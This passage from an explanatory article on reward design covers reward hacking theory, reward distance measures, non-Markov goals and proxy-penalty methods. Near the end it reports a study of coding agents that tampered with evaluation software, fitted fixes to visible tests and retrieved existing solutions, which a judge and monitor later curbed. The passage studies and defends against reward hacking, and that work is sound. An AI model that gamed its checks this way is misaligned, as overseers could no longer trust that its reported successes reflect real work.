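| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen always, attic nine times in ten | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The attic proxy is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The other proxy is safe if the robot follows a fixed plan, because any such plan that scores higher cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which makes up for a dirty kitchen. This guarantee fails in the last row, where the robot does not follow a fixed plan. A robot that cleans the attic only nine times in ten scores below one that always cleans it, even though the first robot also cleans the kitchen every time.

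Ignoring differences in value is risky too. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is safe for fixed plans. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy still ranks the attic and bedroom together, which are worth only 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

The two safe proxies pass the same tests of sign, size and order as the unsafe ones, so a designer can tell them apart only by knowing what the rooms are worth.

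### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for any finite set of policies. For any true reward, some proxy is unhackable on that set without being constant or equivalent to the true reward.

One way to find such a reward is to start with the true reward's weights and gradually change them into their opposites. At some point, two policies that the true reward ranks differently tie for the first time, just before their order would reverse. The reward at that point no longer distinguishes between those two policies, but it hasn't reversed the order of any pair.

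*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this proof also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. If they do all lie on one line, all the policies tie at the same moment, and the reward at that moment is constant.

The result guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but finding it this way requires knowing the true reward. Training also doesn't usually choose from a finite list of policies. A neural network sets the probability of each action, and training can change that probability by tiny amounts, so the result for all policies is more relevant.

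The 2026 paper also studies a similar problem with simulators. Suppose the north corridor takes ten steps and the south corridor takes 20, but the simulator shows the south corridor as only five steps long. Even with a perfect reward, a policy that goes south would score higher than one that goes north in the simulator and lower in the building. The paper proves that, over large sets of policies, such reversals are essentially unavoidable unless the simulator ranks policies exactly as the real environment does. For finite sets, it finds no guarantee like the one for rewards. The small models used for exhaustive checks have the same weakness as simulators.

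### How much the theorem rules out

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". One reversal anywhere makes two rewards hackable, even if no training run would ever find it. They note that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so a reward that undervalues solving it does little harm.

The definition also does not measure how much true reward is lost in a reversal. In the two-office example, the proxy's best policy is to go north every day, which is also one of the best policies for the true reward. A robot that learned that policy would lose no true reward, even though the pair is hackable.

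"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. It suggests counting such a reversal only if the true rewards differ by more than a set amount, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. Either would bring the definition closer to practice, but the first requires the true reward and the second requires a model of training. The paper also stresses that a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking, and suggests that people had usually avoided it until then by taking some care.

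The theorem rules out a proof of safety that covers every policy, unless the designer can show that the reward ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. It does not show that a reward that passes the checks will fail.

### Distances from the true reward

Researchers have developed ways to measure how far two rewards are from ranking every policy the same way. Subtracting one reward's values from the other's would be misleading, because the values can differ greatly even when the rankings are identical.

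*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes the best-known measure, EPIC. It first converts each reward to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two results over a set of steps and turns it into a distance:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to every step doesn't change this distance. It is 0 for perfect correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for exact opposites.

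*STARC* (2023) introduced a family of distances between rewards that equal 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. These distances also give upper and lower limits on the worst-case regret, the most that a policy can lose on one reward when training optimises the other. On the scale in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a distance near 1 means that the two rewards rank policies in nearly opposite orders.

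All of these measures compare a reward with the true one, which must therefore be known. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for datasets that already contain the true reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead uses the trajectory alignment coefficient, the measure of agreement between rankings described earlier, but also compares a learned reward with a known one.

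This works for research on benchmarks, but a designer who could write the true reward as a program would train on it. Usually the true reward exists only as a person's judgement, so the designer can sample it by asking that person about particular runs. For the scanning robot, those runs would have to include one with a scan in the loading bay.

### Fitting a reward to its tests

Even when a reference reward is available, a reward's distance from it may be a poor predictor of how well that reward trains an agent. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined methods that repeatedly revise a reward and keep the best version. It measured the EPIC distance between each version and the benchmark's own reward over 1,024 steps taken by a competent policy.

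Revising the rewards improved the trained policies but did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's, so a rising score was not evidence of a closer match. The correlation between a reward's distance from the benchmark's and the policy's score was −0.08 on robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on tasks with simulated bodies, although it reached −0.4 and +0.4 on individual tasks. The distances cover only situations that a successful policy visits, so they may miss differences that matter to a policy early in training.

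Such revision risks overfitting, in which a designer adjusts a reward until it works with one particular learning algorithm or discount. Booth and colleagues warned of this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). The driving review found that trial and error is common.

The delivery robot's original crash penalty of 0.3 shows how this can happen. The parity check showed that parking beats an immediate crash with γ = 0.95, so a designer who trains with that discount may see no reason to change the penalty. With γ = 0.99, however, parking returns −0.39 and an immediate crash −0.31, so the same penalty is too small to make crashing worse than parking.

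A designer can overfit to the checks in the same way. If one of the reference trajectories fails, the quickest repair is often a special rule for that trajectory. After several such repairs, the reward passes every check in the table, but this is no longer independent evidence that the reward is right. It helps to have someone else write extra trajectories and to run them only after the reward is final. These can reveal a repair that was too narrow, but they won't reveal a mistaken assumption that everyone shares, such as that a scan means a delivery.

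### Goals that no Markov reward can express

Sometimes the designer knows exactly what the agent should do, but no Markov reward, the usual kind, can express it. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, so it can't depend on what happened earlier unless the state records it.

Suppose a robot passes two junctions, and people in the corridor can predict its path if it keeps to the same side at both. Left twice and right twice are both fine, but the robot shouldn't switch sides. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for going left at the two junctions, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards for going right. Without a discount,

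$$(a_1 + a_2) + (b_1 + b_2) = (a_1 + b_2) + (b_1 + a_2)$$

The left side adds up the returns of the two good plans, and the right side adds up those of the two bad ones. If both good plans returned more than both bad ones, the left side would be larger, which is impossible.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction but may choose which one. The paper considers three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each, it proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

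They also tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of these sets had no suitable reward. Such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike.

The designer can often solve the problem by adding the relevant part of the past to the state, but has to know which part that is. If the state at the second junction records which side the robot chose at the first, a reward for repeating that choice is easy to write. The checkpoint potential needed a list of visited checkpoints for the same reason.

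For small environments, Abel and colleagues provide an efficient program that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It turns the task into a list of inequalities, such as "this policy must score higher than that one", and searches for a reward that satisfies them all. The designer must supply the acceptable policies or rankings, so the program can't account for a requirement the designer leaves out.

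They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A reward that is right for one building may therefore need redesigning for the next, even if the task is the same.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a Markovian reward can express three kinds of goal. The first is to balance several objectives, the second is to avoid risk even if that lowers the average return, and the third concerns what the agent could do, such as always being able to get back to its charger.

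### Errors in learned rewards

When the reward is a learned model, the designer can measure its average error on new examples, but a low error doesn't guarantee a good policy. Suppose a learned reward is right in 999 of every 1,000 situations and 10 points too high in the other one. Its average error is 0.01, but a policy that keeps returning to the faulty situation can get the extra 10 points every time.

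Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found this pattern in several simulations. In one, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the designer wants short journey times. Average speed is a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter journey times in normal traffic. But cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still.

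Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking less strictly than Skalse and colleagues do. Their definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires the proxy and the true reward to be positively correlated in the situations the policy encounters. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, the two-office proxy isn't hackable, because its best policy is also best for the true reward. The scanning reward is hackable if the base policy delivers parcels properly.

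This is the main reply to the earlier theorem, because it comes with a guarantee for policies that stay close enough to the base policy. To measure closeness, Laidlaw and colleagues use μ, the visit counts rescaled to add up to 1:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{base}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

Let ΔR be a policy's improvement over the base policy in true reward, and ΔP its improvement on the proxy. Each is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. They prove that

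$$\Delta R \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose r = 0.8. A policy that spends all its time in situations that make up half of the base policy's experience, in their usual proportions, has χ² = 1. Its proxy score must rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any real improvement. If those situations make up only 1% of the base policy's experience, χ² is 99 and the required rise is about 6 standard deviations.

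They turned this into a training method that subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy. They compared it with the penalty common in language-model training, which looks only at how the policy's actions differ in each state. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visit counts | True reward |
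|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty did much worse than the base policy. Policies trained with the penalty on visit counts beat the base policy in all four tasks. In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action very little but moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, so actions alone are a poor guide.

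These results are for the best penalty strength they tried, which a designer couldn't identify this way without the true reward. They report that the visit-count penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, so the exact choice matters less. Staying close to a mediocre base policy also limits how much the trained policy can improve. In the pandemic task, the penalised policy gained about 1 point over the base policy, while training on the true reward gained almost 10.

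The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes encounters. Suppose the scanning robot's base policy always scans at the door. Scans and arrivals then coincide perfectly in its runs, so r = 1, and the formula for the penalty's strength gives zero. The data include no scans in the bay, so they can't show that those scans differ from scans at the door. A designer would have to forbid unfamiliar situations separately, or include some misplaced scans in the data.

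Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst reward consistent with the known correlation. In their method, too, the correlation does not limit the reward in situations the reference policy never visits, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad.

### Limiting or correcting the training

Another approach is to optimise the proxy less strongly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, as optimisation gets stronger, the true reward changes direction at most once. If so, a designer could strengthen the optimisation until the true reward starts to fall, then stop.

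The paper's only stated assumption is that the true reward is bounded, but this can't be enough. Suppose four outputs have proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. Before training, the second is a tenth as likely as the first, the third a thousandth as likely as the second, and the fourth a hundred-thousandth as likely as the third. If training weights each output by e to the power of its proxy score times the training strength, then as the strength increases, the average true reward rises from 0.09 to 0.83, falls to 0.17 and rises again to 0.91. Measuring the average at a few strengths therefore doesn't show what it is at others, and each measurement requires the true reward.

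A designer can also use the trained policy to find errors in the reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the proxy reward and ask whether a run from it is better than a run from a reference policy. They use the answers to learn a correction to add to the proxy, then repeat the process. When the proxy ranks two runs wrongly, the method mainly lowers the reward for the worse run instead of raising it for the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high.

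On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The experiments used simulated preferences based on the true reward instead of human answers, so they don't show how well the method works when people make mistakes.

For the scanning robot, the first trained policy would scan in the bay, and a person would prefer the run in which the parcel arrives. The correction could then lower the reward for a scan in the bay, if the state records where the scan happened. This finds the fault without anyone having to predict it, but only after training.

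### Verifiers that fall behind

A repair may also stop working as the agent improves. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes this problem from the team's work on training coding agents. The agents fix faults in software projects, and each fix earns the reward if it passes a set of tests.

Tests for a code repair task can be checked by confirming that they fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code, much like a check with reference trajectories. Some tests that pass this check are still wrong for the task. One kind examines a feature unrelated to the instructions, and another requires the agent to reproduce a spelling mistake in the original code.

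The Qwen Team had also closed some known shortcuts. They removed later changes from each project's history, since these could reveal the answer, and they cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. They then looked for suspicious behaviour in the agents' attempts:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | – | 60% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8% | 41% |
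| Fitting the fix to visible tests | 30% | 52% |
| Searching the project's history | 21% | 57% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7% | 62% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4% | 72% |

Attempts that searched the history passed slightly less often than average, which suggests that closing this shortcut helped, but attempts that retrieved a solution passed much more often. These are only correlations, and an agent may be more likely to try a shortcut when a task is hard. Still, the results fit the Qwen Team's explanation that better agents find shortcuts that nobody closed in advance.

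The remedy adds a judge that filters out badly specified tasks and a monitor that examines how the agent reached its answer. On three sets of programming problems, the share the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all problems, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, and anyone who tracked only that total would have concluded that the remedy made the agent worse.

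The Qwen Team conclude that no fixed reward can remain effective as agents improve, and that verifiers have to develop alongside them. Their experiments support this for the tests they used, but not in general. They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide every question about what other programs do. But a verifier doesn't have to decide every case, because it can reject any program it can't confirm is correct. Where a program can calculate the true reward exactly, as in the access-rule task, a better agent has no errors in the reward to exploit.

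Most tasks have no such program, and for those tasks a reward's test results also depend on how capable the agents were when the designer chose the test cases. A designer who moves to a stronger model should therefore look for new exploits, even if the reward, its settings and its verifier have stayed the same.
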